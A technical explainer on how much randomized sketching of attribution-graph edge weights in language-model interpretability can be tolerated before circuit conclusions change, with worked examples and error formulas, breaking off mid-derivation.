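# How much randomized sketching attribution graphs can tolerate before circuit conclusions change

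## What are attribution graphs and what is concluded from them?

An attribution graph is a directed graph whose nodes are parts of a neural network and whose edges estimate how strongly one part influences another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, build these graphs to explain why a language model produced a particular output. The full graph is usually far too large to study, so they prune it and offer the remaining subgraph, called the circuit, as the explanation of the behaviour.

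The edge weights come from derivatives, and computing all of them can take thousands of passes through the model. Sketching takes less computation because it multiplies the matrix of derivatives by only a few random vectors and estimates the weights from the products. These estimates are noisy, and the noise can put the wrong edges into the circuit. The tolerable amount of noise depends on how the weight is defined and what the researcher wants to conclude from the graph.

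### Residual stream, features and Jacobian

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and updates it layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention heads move information between token positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each position separately and nonlinearly. Ignoring normalization, both take a linear projection of the stream as input and add their output back to it. An early layer can therefore influence a much later one directly, and one can calculate this connection by multiplying the early layer's output weights with the later layer's input weights.

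Single neurons make poor graph nodes because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. A transcoder is a wide auxiliary network that avoids this problem by imitating an MLP with units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often name what a feature responds to, such as the word "digital". Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how its activation depends on the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which is multiplied by that activation and added to the stream. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer variant, in which a feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder in the paper for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token.

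If x is the residual stream at an early point and y is the stream at a later point, the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to x. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in y_i per unit change in x_j. Automatic differentiation software rarely forms J in full and instead computes products with it. A forward product takes a direction d at the early point and gives J d, the resulting change at the later point. A backward product, or vector-Jacobian product (VJP), takes a set of weights e at the later point and gives e^T J, a weighted sum of the rows of J. Each backward pass through the model computes one VJP.

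### The weight of an edge

Take a source feature s with activation a_s and decoder vector d_s, and a later target feature t with encoder vector e_t. The weight of the edge between them is

A(s→t) = a_s · e_t^T J d_s

With a cross-layer transcoder, the source has one decoder vector for each layer it contributes to. Each vector gives one term, and the weight is the sum of these terms over the layers before the target.

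The J in this formula is the Jacobian of a modified version of the model. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their values on the prompt, and they block derivatives through the MLPs, which the features replace. The remaining computation is linear, so J is a sum over all paths from the source to the target through residual connections and attention heads. Effects that pass through a third feature belong to other edges. The weights of all edges into a target then add up to its preactivation (the value before the activation threshold), apart from constant terms. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore describe the weights as exact in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation. They are exact for the frozen model, in which the attention patterns are fixed, and this leaves unexplained why the attention heads attend where they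 do.

A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. Let the residual stream be three numbers wide, with one attention head between source and target and both features at the same token position. The source has activation 3 and decoder vector d = (1, 0, 2), and the target has encoder vector e = (2, 1, 0). Suppose that the frozen Jacobian has these rows:

- (1, 0, −1)
- (0, 1, 0.5)
- (0, 0, 1)

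The ones on the diagonal represent the stream passing through unchanged, and the other two nonzero entries come from the head. The backward product is e^T J = 2 · (1, 0, −1) + 1 · (0, 1, 0.5) = (2, 1, −1.5). Its dot product with d is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1. Multiplying this by the activation gives an edge weight of −3, so the source lowers the target's preactivation by 3.

That −3 is the sum of two larger contributions, 3 · (e · d) = +6 from the path straight through the stream and −9 from the path through the head. A modest error in either path can therefore be large relative to the edge. If the head's contribution were off by a third, the edge could vanish, and with a slightly larger error it could turn positive.

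The vector (2, 1, −1.5) does not depend on the source. For a second source with activation 1 and decoder vector (0, 2, 0), one more dot product gives an edge weight of +2 into the same target, without another pass through the model. One backward pass therefore covers all edges into one target, and the number of passes grows with the number of targets. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. The PyPI documentation for the *circuit-tracer* package lists a default maximum of 7,500 feature nodes per graph. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies the method to image-generating models, stops at 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one H100 processor.

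### Edge attribution patching and squared strengths

An older way of scoring edges needs no transcoder. Its nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, and it compares a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", with a corrupted one, such as "The key on the cabinet". A metric measures the behaviour being studied, here the model's preference for a plural verb. In activation patching, the researcher overwrites the activation on one edge with its value from the corrupted run and records how much the metric changes. This requires one forward pass per edge, and GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers still use to test methods, has 32,491 edges.

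Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiment with a first-order approximation. In the notation of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the score of the edge from u to v is

(z_u' − z_u)^T ∇_v L

where z_u and z_u' are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt and ∇_v L is the gradient of a loss L with respect to the input of v. If the difference is (2, −1, 3) and the gradient is (0.5, −1, 0), the score is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, a predicted rise of 2 in the loss. The formula resembles the one for attribution graphs, but the derivative ends somewhere else. An attribution-graph edge stops at the target feature, whereas an EAP score runs through v to the final output and includes everything that happens on the way. Since there is a single number at the end, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every edge in the model.

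EAP is also approximate without added random noise, because it freezes no part of the model and the true response to patching is nonlinear. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared EAP scores with activation patching on a Python docstring completion task and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). Their EAP circuits still matched earlier hand-found circuits better overall than circuits from a slower patching-based search. *Beyond Patching* (2026) restates the known failure that an important edge receives a low score where the loss is locally flat, because the gradient there is near zero. The variant EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs.

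Attribution-graph weights and EAP scores can be positive or negative, so they can cancel when one graph combines many tokens or inputs. An edge with weight −3 on one input and +3 on another sums to zero, although it was active both times. Mazur and colleagues sum signed weights over positions and note that this can hide cancellations. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) instead take the root mean square over inputs and target tokens, which for −3 and +3 gives 3. Their method still adds contributions from different source tokens with their signs before squaring, so some cancellation remains. A weight of this kind is an edge strength, which is never negative. The square root does not affect the ranking, so the sum of squares works equally well. However, edge strengths do not distinguish promotion from suppression. Bushnaq and colleagues found little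 benefit from their method on language models, but that result concerns their choice of features more than the squaring of edges.

### From graph to circuit

Making a circuit means scoring the edges, ranking them, and cutting off the list at some point. Syed and colleagues sort edges by absolute score and keep the top k. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also use absolute scores but add edges by a greedy search, which gave better circuits than simple sorting. They then delete nodes that have lost all their inputs or all their outputs. They aim for circuits that contain 1 to 2 percent of the edges and recover at least 85 percent of the model's performance. Ameisen and colleagues rank by influence on the output along all paths rather than by the weight of the single edge.

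Sorting edges by the absolute value of their scores keeps those that matter because they hurt the model's performance. Sorting by signed score would discard them in favour of edges that help. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) instead keeps only edges with a positive contribution, so a negative edge drops out of the circuit however strong it is.

### What an error could change

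Noise in the weights can change four conclusions: the order of the edges, membership in the circuit, the sign of an edge, and the mechanism a researcher infers. An error large enough to change one of these may leave the others intact. In the worked example, the two sources have absolute weights of 3 and 2. Errors that add up to more than 1 can swap their order, but both may stay in the circuit if the cutoff is 0.5, and only an error above 3 can reverse the sign of the stronger one.

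The order of edges matters when someone reports the strongest inputs to a feature. For most other purposes, it matters near the cutoff, where a swap changes which edges are included. The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with 90 in common have an index of 90/110, or 0.82. With 50 in common, the index is 50/150, or 0.33, even though each circuit shares half its edges with the other. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, use the index to measure the stability of circuits and warn that the selection step can turn small fluctuations in scores into large differences in structure.

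Two circuits can differ in many edges and still do the same job, so overlap needs a companion. Faithfulness is how well a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. To measure it, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov run the model on clean prompts while feeding every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value, and then normalize:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here "circuit" is the circuit's score on the metric, and the other two terms are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. If the full model scores 3.0 on clean prompts and 0.5 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 2.7 has a faithfulness of 2.2/2.5 = 0.88. Méloux and colleagues use a coarser measure, the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the model's. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that high overlap with a known circuit does not guarantee faithfulness. A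 circuit's faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the missing edges (zeros, averages or corrupted values), and *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) points out that this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Faithfulness is a practical measure for sketching because, once the circuit is fixed, the test runs the model itself and does not use the noisy edge weights.

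Much of an attribution graph's meaning depends on the signs of its edges. Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their model completes with "basketball". One path leads from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another leads from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football". If those negative edges came out positive, the Jordan path would seem to promote football as well. A circuit chosen by absolute weight could therefore contain the right edges but lead to the wrong conclusion because their signs were wrong. With EAP, a positive score also has opposite meanings depending on whether L is a loss or a measure of success.

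The mechanism is the hardest of the four to score because a person has to read it from the graph. Researchers usually group features with similar roles into supernodes and describe the paths between the groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping with a method that ignores the attribution flow between features, so edge errors could alter its groups only by changing which features are in the graph. Grouping gives some protection against noise, but less for small groups. In a graph for the made-up acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues have six features in the group that promotes D as the first letter and only one in the group that promotes A as the next letter, so losing one feature from the D group would barely change it, while losing the only feature in the A group would delete that group.

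Other mechanistic claims depend directly on which features a graph contains. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built one graph for the model's next token and another for a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the model's activations. On their main test model, removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed the token in 92 to 100 percent of cases and left the probe's score almost unchanged. They concluded that separate mechanisms produce the token and the probe's score. This comparison requires each feature to be in the right graph.

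These interventions are also the main way to check a proposed mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by suppressing groups of features and observing the downstream effects. Such a test can expose a false edge that noise has added, but it is much less likely to recover a true edge that noise has removed, because the researcher has no reason to test a connection that is not in the graph.

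## Which edge attributions can random probes estimate?

Random probes can estimate both signed edges and edge strengths. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they average out to the exact value over many random draws. Whether they are worth using depends on how much compute the exact value takes, because for some kinds of edge a single backward pass already gives all the exact values.

### The cost of exact edges

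Computing exact edge attributions takes one backward pass per target, and the targets include output tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies whether the Qwen-3 language models plan ahead, starts the pass for an output token from that token's unembedding vector (the weights that turn the final residual stream into the token's score) minus the average unembedding vector over all tokens.

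EAP has a single target, the loss, so probes would add noise to its scores without saving a backward pass. An attribution graph has thousands of targets, but computing it exactly can still be quick. The Qwen-3 study limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features and at most 10 output tokens, and attribution took from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. Batching helps a lot, since *circuit-tracer*, a package by Hanna and colleagues, runs backward passes in batches of 256 by default and so handles 7,500 targets in about 30 batches. *ADAG* (2026), which automatically writes descriptions of attribution graphs, is also fast because it batches backward passes and Jacobians better and spreads inputs over several GPUs. For one short prompt, then, a sketch has to be faster than an exact method that takes about a minute.

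The number of backward passes needed to compute edges exactly grows quickly with the number of token positions, because a feature that is active at several positions is a separate target at each. The image model that Mazur and colleagues studied has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, and their graphs for image features have a median of about 10,000 nodes before they merge positions. Their limit of 1,000 backward passes in 40 minutes implies 2.4 seconds per pass, so 10,000 passes would take between six and seven hours for one graph. Averaging edges over 500 texts would take 500 times as many passes as computing them on one.

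Computing the signed sum of an edge's attributions over all target positions doesn't require random probes. Because backpropagation is linear, a researcher can place the encoder vector at every position at once and get the exact sum from one backward pass. Random signs become useful when the researcher needs to square the terms before adding them, or wants each term separately.

### Edge strengths from squared backward products

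Suppose that an edge connects two whole blocks of activations, and that its strength is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J between them. The exact calculation takes one backward pass for each row of J. The Hutchinson estimator needs far fewer passes if the researcher can accept some error. It estimates the trace of a matrix B (the sum of its diagonal entries), and the right choice here is B = J J^T, because the i-th diagonal entry of J J^T is the sum of squares of row i of J. The procedure is short:

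1. Draw a Rademacher vector z with one random sign for each row of J.
2. Run one backward pass from z, which gives z^T J.
3. Square the entries of the result and add them up.
4. Repeat with m probes and take the average.

The number from step 3 is z^T J J^T z, or z^T B z. Written out, it is

z^T B z = Σ_i B_ii z_i² + Σ_{i≠j} B_ij z_i z_j

Every z_i² equals 1, so the first sum is exactly the trace. In the second sum, the product z_i z_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so each term averages to zero. This makes the estimator unbiased, and all its error comes from the off-diagonal entries of B, which measure how much the rows of J overlap.

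The small Jacobian from the worked example has rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1), and its squared entries sum to 4.25. The probe (1, 1, 1) gives the backward product (1, 1, 0.5), whose squared entries sum to an estimate of 2.25. The probes (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) give estimates of 4.25, 2.25 and 8.25. The remaining four probes are these with all signs flipped, so they give the same estimates. The average is 4.25, but a single probe can give almost twice that or about half.

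Probes with normally distributed entries would also give unbiased estimates, but the squares of those entries vary around 1, which adds error to the first sum. Dong and Liu made this argument in *Stochastic Estimation with Z2 Noise* in 1994, for a particle physics problem that required the trace of the inverse of a matrix with more than a million rows. They calculated that matching the accuracy of random signs would take 2.4 times as many normally distributed probes.

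One backward pass from z reaches every earlier layer, so the same m passes estimate the strengths of all edges into the target block. Multiplying z^T J by one source feature's decoder vector before squaring gives the strength of that feature's edge into the block. Squaring removes the sign, as it does for any edge strength.

### Signed edges from a random sum of targets

One can keep the signs by attaching a random sign to each target and backpropagating all the targets together. The n targets have encoder vectors e_1 to e_n, each at its own layer and position.

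1. Draw a random sign σ_t for each target.
2. Place σ_t e_t at the input point of every target and run a single backward pass.
3. At each source s, multiply the gradient by the decoder vector and the activation. The result is the signed sum Σ_u σ_u A(s→u) over all targets u.
4. To estimate the edge into target t, multiply this sum by σ_t.
5. Repeat with new signs and average over the m probes.

Step 4 gives

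σ_t Σ_u σ_u A(s→u) = A(s→t) + Σ_{u≠t} σ_t σ_u A(s→u)

The edge of interest has the factor σ_t² = 1, while every other edge out of the same source has a random sign and averages to zero. The targets may lie in different layers, because the frozen model blocks derivatives through the MLPs and no target's gradient can pass through another feature. A target that comes before the source contributes nothing.

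In the worked example, the first source had an edge of −3 into the target and the second had an edge of +2. A second target at the same point, with encoder vector (0, 0, 1), has backward product (0, 0, 1), so its exact edges are +6 from the first source and 0 from the second. If both targets get the same random sign, the sketch returns −3 + 6 = 3 for both of the first source's edges. If the signs differ, it returns −9 and 9. The averages equal the exact edges, −3 and 6, but when the random signs match, the estimate of the −3 edge has the wrong sign. The second source has no edge into the second target, so the estimate of its edge into the first target is exactly 2 every time.

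The error of an edge therefore depends on the other edges that leave the same source. If a source has one strong edge, the probes estimate that edge well and the weak ones poorly. Dong and Liu met the same limit when they multiplied by a probe's entries to recover single entries of an inverse matrix. They did not expect the method to work for entries far from the diagonal, because those entries were exponentially small while the error stayed constant.

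With 100 probes, this sketch would need 100 backward passes, compared with 7,500 for the exact graph. It also requires the complete list of targets before the first backward pass, but this is easy to meet because one forward pass shows which features are active.

### Signed edges from random projections

A different way to estimate signed edges is to compress the vectors. The weight of an edge is a dot product between the decoder vector d_s and the backpropagated encoder vector J^T e_t, times the activation a_s. Both vectors are as wide as the residual stream, often thousands of numbers. One can project both onto m random sign vectors r_1 to r_m and take the dot product of the projections:

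A(s→t) ≈ a_s · (1/m) Σ_i (e_t^T J r_i)(r_i^T d_s)

Sending r_i forward through the frozen model gives J r_i at the later point, and the dot product of J r_i with each encoder vector there gives the first bracket for that target. The second bracket uses only the decoder vectors. For sources at one point in the model, m forward products are therefore enough to estimate the edges from every source to every later target. This avoids running a backward pass for each target and then projecting the result, which would take more compute because the backward passes account for most of it.

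The estimate is unbiased because, for a random sign vector r, the matrix r r^T is the identity on average. Its diagonal entries are all 1 and its other entries average to zero, so inserting it between J and d_s leaves the expected value unchanged. Oktay, McGreivy and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Automatic Differentiation*, used the same identity to save memory during training. They inserted random matrices with this property into the chain of Jacobians that makes up a gradient, and in some experiments built them from random signs. The gradients stayed unbiased, but when they inserted a random matrix at each layer, the variance grew exponentially with depth and training failed to converge. This is a good reason to insert the random matrix at only one point in edge attribution and compute the rest of the path exactly.

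Even one insertion can make the estimate noisy. For the edge of −3 in the worked example, the probes (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) give estimates of 13.5, −13.5, −4.5 and −7.5. These average −3, but a single probe is off by 8.25 on average, compared with 6 for the signed sum of two targets. This noise comes from the dimensions of the residual stream, and it would be just as large if the source had no other edges. By contrast, the signed sum of targets is exact when there is only one target, because it is then an ordinary backward pass.

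With projection, however, a researcher who has kept the forward products in memory can add a target later using only a few dot products. The main complication is that sources write to the residual stream at many layers and positions, and each of these points needs its own random vector. A researcher can send a separate probe from each point, which multiplies the number of passes, or start independent random vectors at all points in the same pass. The second option is still unbiased, but the signals from all other points add further noise. A cross-layer transcoder feature has a decoder vector at several layers, so its edge is a sum of several such estimates.

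### Random signs over token positions in the Local Interaction Basis

The direct precedent for sketching an interaction graph is the Local Interaction Basis of Bushnaq and colleagues. They wanted to describe a network's activations by directions that affect later computation and interact with few others. Their algorithm works backwards from the last layer. In each layer it first finds the principal components of the activations, drops those with almost no variance and rescales the rest to equal variance. It then collects the Jacobians from this layer to the already transformed features of the next one and builds the matrix

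M_jj' = mean over inputs and target positions s of Σ_t Σ_i (∂f_{i,s}/∂f_{j,t}) (∂f_{i,s}/∂f_{j',t})

Here i is a feature in the next layer at token position s, and j and j' are directions in the current layer at token position t. The eigenvectors of M are the new directions. The algorithm discards those with eigenvalues near zero, because they have no influence on the next layer, and scales the others by their importance.

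Bushnaq and colleagues compute the edges afterwards. For each input, the attribution A_{(i,s),j} is feature j's activation times the derivative of f_{i,s}, summed over source positions. They define it with integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along the line from zero to the actual activations, but in practice they evaluate the derivative only at the actual activations. The edge is the root mean square of these attributions over inputs and target positions.

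Both steps need derivatives between every pair of token positions. The Jacobians for GPT-2 small came from 500 texts with 512,000 tokens in total, or 1,024 tokens per text. The exact calculation would therefore take 1,024 backward passes per text for each target feature. Bushnaq and colleagues instead draw a random sign φ_s for each target position, add up φ_s f_{i,s} over the positions, and differentiate this one sum. For the edges, this gives

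(E_ij)² ≈ mean over inputs of (1/T) (Σ_s φ_s A_{(i,s),j})²

where T is the number of positions. This is the Hutchinson estimator with one sign per token position. With R probes per input (m in the notation used so far), the cost falls from O(T²) to O(RT).

They used one probe per input in all experiments and drew new signs for every input. For attention layers, they found that the error from using only one probe was typically small next to the error from the limited number of inputs, and they preferred to spend any extra computation on new inputs. Computing the basis for GPT-2 small took on the order of 24 GPU-hours. If all of that time had scaled with the number of backward passes, using 1,024 passes instead of one would have taken about 25,000 GPU-hours.

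Bushnaq and colleagues also state that one probe is exact for MLP layers, because an MLP never moves information between positions. This is true for the matrix M, where the sum over source positions t is outside the product of derivatives. Only one target position contributes at each t, and its random sign cancels when multiplied by itself. But the printed edge formula sums over source positions before squaring, so one probe is not exact there. For example, if an MLP layer has attributions of 3 and −1 at two positions, the exact sum of squares is 10, but one probe gives either (3 − 1)² = 4 or (3 + 1)² = 16. The estimate is still unbiased, and for an MLP one could make it exact by squaring each position's contribution before adding them.

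The same method failed when they extended it from positions to features. The formula for M also contains a sum over the target features i, which takes one backward pass per feature, and they tried to estimate this sum with random signs too. They considered both separate and shared signs for features and positions. The error was large even when they used as many probes for the feature index as there were features, although that number of passes is enough to compute the sum exactly. They kept the full sum over features and used random signs only for positions.

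They don't quantify or explain this error, but a likely cause is the overlap between Jacobian rows. Two features at the same position usually depend on the same activations, so their cross terms are large, while features at different positions depend mostly on activations at their own position. Using a full set of random vectors doesn't fix this, because independent sign vectors are not exactly perpendicular to one another. Dong and Liu measured how far such vectors are from perpendicular in 500 dimensions. Extrapolating their fit to 500 probes gives an average error of about 0.03 in each of the almost 250,000 off-diagonal entries of a matrix that should be the identity. The same failure could also affect any sketch that mixes many features, including the random sum of targets, although it was found in a matrix whose eigenvectors had to be accurate, not in a list of edges.

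Bushnaq and colleagues did not report how edge rankings or the set of retained edges change with the number of probes. Their closest test was an ablation in which they sorted edges by estimated size and removed them starting with the smallest. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80 to 95 percent of the edges between layers while the loss rose by less than 0.1. The one-probe estimates must therefore carry information about which edges are expendable. But the test did not compare the estimates with exact values, so it cannot show how many edges were misranked.

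Their successful experiments provide even less evidence about sketching. Neither needed the approximation, because the image classifier has no token positions and the transformer trained on modular addition has inputs of three tokens. The language models did need it, but the basis did not help there. Apollo Research, where most of the team worked, reported in a summary on the forum LessWrong that interactions were only slightly sparser than with plain principal components in TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and no sparser in GPT-2 small. The researchers found no modules or interpretable features in either model.

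The paper attributes the poor result to its assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which is plausible given how well sparse dictionaries with many more features have worked. Noise from using only one probe per text could also have contributed. The basis did somewhat better on TinyStories-1M, where the Jacobians came from 50,000 texts instead of 500, and the paper suggests the larger dataset as one possible reason. But each additional text also added a new probe, so the improvement could have come from more texts or more probes. Running more probes on the same texts could have separated the two effects.

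## How large is the error on a single edge?

With m probes, the typical error in an edge strength is at most √(2/m) of its true value, or 14 percent for 100 probes. The error in a signed edge has no such bound because it depends mostly on quantities other than the edge's own value. The estimate for a weak signed edge can therefore easily be several times too large or have the wrong sign.

### The variance of an edge strength

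With one Rademacher probe z, the error of the Hutchinson estimator is the sum of B_ij z_i z_j over all pairs i ≠ j. Because B is symmetric, B_ij and B_ji multiply the same product, so the error equals 2 Σ_{i<j} B_ij z_i z_j. Each product z_i z_j has variance 1, and products of different pairs are uncorrelated. For example, z_1 z_2 times z_1 z_3 leaves z_2 z_3, which averages to zero. The variances therefore add up, and averaging over m independent probes divides the total by m:

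Var = (4/m) Σ_{i<j} B_ij² = (2/m) (‖B‖_F² − Σ_i B_ii²)

Here ‖B‖_F² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries of B. In the worked example, the off-diagonal entries of B = J J^T are −0.5, −1 and 0.5, so the estimate from one probe has variance 4 · (0.25 + 1 + 0.25) = 6. The four equally likely estimates, 2.25, 4.25, 2.25 and 8.25, have the same variance around the true value of 4.25. The standard deviation is 2.4, or 58 percent of the edge strength, and 100 probes reduce it to 5.8 percent.

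With Gaussian probes, the estimate has variance 2‖B‖_F²/m, which includes the diagonal entries of B. In the example, this raises the variance from 6 to 19.1, so Gaussian probes would need 3.2 times as many backward passes to match random signs. The advantage of random signs depends on how much of B lies on its diagonal, and it almost disappears when the off-diagonal entries dominate. Random signs never do worse than Gaussian probes, because no probe with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 gives an estimate with lower variance than a Rademacher vector does.

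Probes that consist mostly of zeros are a worse choice. If two thirds of the entries are zero and the rest are ±√3, the trace estimate has the same variance as with Gaussian probes. *Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating the Diagonal of a Real Symmetric Matrix* (Hallman, Ipsen and Saibaba, 2022) advises against such sparse vectors because their estimates barely reached one correct digit even with many samples. The zeros would also save little time in edge attribution, since a backward pass takes about as long from a few targets as from all of them.

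The simplest edge strength is a single squared vector norm, Σ_s a_s², where a_s is the attribution at target position s. One probe estimates it as (Σ_s z_s a_s)². Then B_ij = a_i a_j, and dividing the variance by the square of the true value gives

relative variance = (2/m) (1 − Σ_s a_s⁴ / (Σ_s a_s²)²)

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the relative standard deviation is at most √(2/m). If all the attribution is at one position, the fraction is 1 and a single probe is exact. For the two attributions of 3 and −1 from the previous section, the formula gives a standard deviation of 6 on a strength of 10, which matches the estimates of 4 and 16. With many positions of similar size, the error is close to the maximum, which is 141 percent for one probe, 45 percent for 10, 14 percent for 100 and 4.5 percent for 1,000.

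In that case a single-probe estimate is very skewed, because it is nearly the square of a normal variable. About a quarter of such estimates fall below a tenth of the true strength, and about one in 22 exceeds four times it. The relative error is smaller for an edge strength that also sums squares over many source directions. How much smaller depends on the singular values of J.

### The error formula of the Local Interaction Basis

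Bushnaq and colleagues give an error formula for their sketched edges, but its printed prefactor is wrong. Let there be N inputs with m probes each and T positions per input, and write Q for the bracket (Σ_s A_s²)² − Σ_s A_s⁴, where A_s is the attribution at position s. They print the variance of the squared edge as

(2/(mN)) Σ_probes Σ_inputs Q/T²

The double sum has mN terms, which cancels the prefactor. By this formula, the error would stay the same regardless of the number of probes or inputs, but the accompanying text states that the variance falls as either increases.

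The correct formula follows from the definition. The squared edge is the average of mN independent estimates, each with variance 2Q/T². The variance of an average is the sum of the variances divided by the square of their number, so

Var = (2/(m²N²)) Σ_probes Σ_inputs Q/T² = (2/(mN)) · (mean of Q over inputs)/T²

The printed version lacks a factor of 1/(mN). With this factor restored, the variance falls as 1/m and as 1/N, as the text claims.

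The corrected formula alone doesn't explain why Bushnaq and colleagues prefer new inputs to more probes, because it treats m and N alike. The missing part is the error from having only a finite sample of inputs. Let V be the variance of the true squared strength between inputs and W the average variance that one probe adds on a single input. The total variance is then

(V + W/m)/N

With a fixed budget of C = mN backward passes, this equals (mV + W)/C, which is smallest at m = 1. Their preference is therefore justified if the edge is meant to be an average over a large supply of texts and forward passes take little compute. A graph of one prompt has no further inputs to add, so only more probes reduce the error.

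One probe per text can estimate an edge quite accurately if many texts contribute to it. If 500 texts contribute equally, the relative standard deviation of the squared edge is at most √(2/500), or 6.3 percent. Taking the square root, as Bushnaq and colleagues do for their edges, roughly halves this to 3.2 percent. But if ten of the texts supply nearly all of the edge's strength, the relative standard deviation of the squared edge can reach 45 percent. With the same probes, the estimate of an edge that matters only in rare contexts is therefore much noisier than that of an edge that is active everywhere.

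### Signed edges from a random sum of targets

In the sketch that attaches a random sign to each target, the error on the edge from source s to target t is the sum of σ_t σ_u A(s→u) over all other targets u. These terms are uncorrelated too, so

Var = (1/m) Σ_{u≠t} A(s→u)²

The variance is the sum of the source's squared weights on all other targets, divided by m. The factor of 2 is gone because each pair of signs now occurs only once. *Stochastic diagonal estimation* (Baston and Nakatsukasa, 2022) derives the same expression for a single diagonal entry of a matrix. That result applies here because the source's edges form the diagonal of a matrix in which every row is the list of those edges.

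The weight of the edge appears nowhere in its own variance. In the worked example, the first source has edges of −3 and +6. One probe estimates the −3 edge with a standard deviation of 6 and the +6 edge with a standard deviation of 3, so the relative errors are 200 and 50 percent. In general, if an edge carries a share p of its source's total squared weight, its relative standard deviation is

√((1 − p)/(p m))

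The table shows how many probes reduce this to 10 percent, calculated from the formula. The exact graph takes 7,500 backward passes.

| Edge's share of the source's squared weight | Probes for a 10 percent standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 100 |
| 10 percent | 900 |
| 1 percent | 9,900 |
| 0.1 percent | 99,900 |

Sketching takes fewer passes than exact computation only for edges with a share above 1/76, or about 1.3 percent. A source can have at most 75 such edges. If a source's weight is spread evenly over all 7,500 targets, none of its edges exceeds that share, and 10 percent accuracy would take about 750,000 probes.

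Targets that the source doesn't influence get the most noise, because all of the source's squared weight lies on other targets. With 100 probes, the typical false weight on such a target is a tenth of the source's overall weight (the square root of its total squared weight). Because the true edge is zero, adding probes never makes the relative error small.

### Signed edges from random projections

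When one compresses the vectors instead, the other targets no longer matter but the lengths of the two vectors do. Let x = J^T e_t be the backpropagated encoder vector and y = a_s d_s the decoder vector times the activation, so that the edge weight is x · y. One probe r gives the estimate (x · r)(r · y). This is again a quadratic form r^T B r, now with B = (x y^T + y x^T)/2. Putting it into the variance formula gives

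Var = (1/m) (‖x‖² ‖y‖² + (x · y)² − 2 Σ_i x_i² y_i²)

For the edge of −3, x is (2, 1, −1.5) and y is (3, 0, 6). The variance with one probe is 326.25 + 9 − 234 = 101.25, so the standard deviation is 10.1, more than three times the edge's magnitude. The subtracted term, 234, is large only because the example has three dimensions. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, it is usually negligible unless a few coordinates dominate both vectors. The variance for Gaussian probes does not include this term.

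Let c be the cosine of the angle between x and y, so that x · y = c ‖x‖ ‖y‖. Without the subtracted term, the relative variance is (1/c² + 1)/m. If c is 0.05, this is 401/m, so a relative error of 20 percent requires 401/0.04, or about 10,000 probes. Each probe is one dimension of the compressed vectors, so in a model with a residual stream 4,096 wide, they would have more than twice as many dimensions as the originals.

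For an edge with a cosine of 0.05, 4,096 random probes would still leave an error of 31 percent, although the same number of forward products with unit vectors would give J exactly. A cosine of 0.05 isn't especially small, since two unrelated random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Reducing the error to 20 percent for an edge of that size takes about 100,000 probes.

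*Suboptimal subspace construction for log-determinant approximation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of a Johnson-Lindenstrauss embedding, a random map that changes the squared length of every vector in a given set by at most a fraction ε. If the set includes x + y and x − y for two unit vectors x and y, the map also preserves their dot product to within ε. This error is absolute, so with ε = 0.1, a dot product of 0.05 can come out as 0.15 or −0.05 even though the map preserves all squared lengths in the set to within 10 percent.

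### From a typical error to a guarantee

The variance describes the typical error, whereas a guarantee has to limit the probability of a large one. The general result for quadratic forms is the Hanson-Wright inequality. In the version of Rudelson and Vershynin (2013), in *Hanson-Wright inequality and sub-gaussian concentration*, the vector X has independent entries with mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal variable, on a scale set by a number K. For any square matrix A and any t ≥ 0, the probability that X^T A X differs from its mean by more than t is at most

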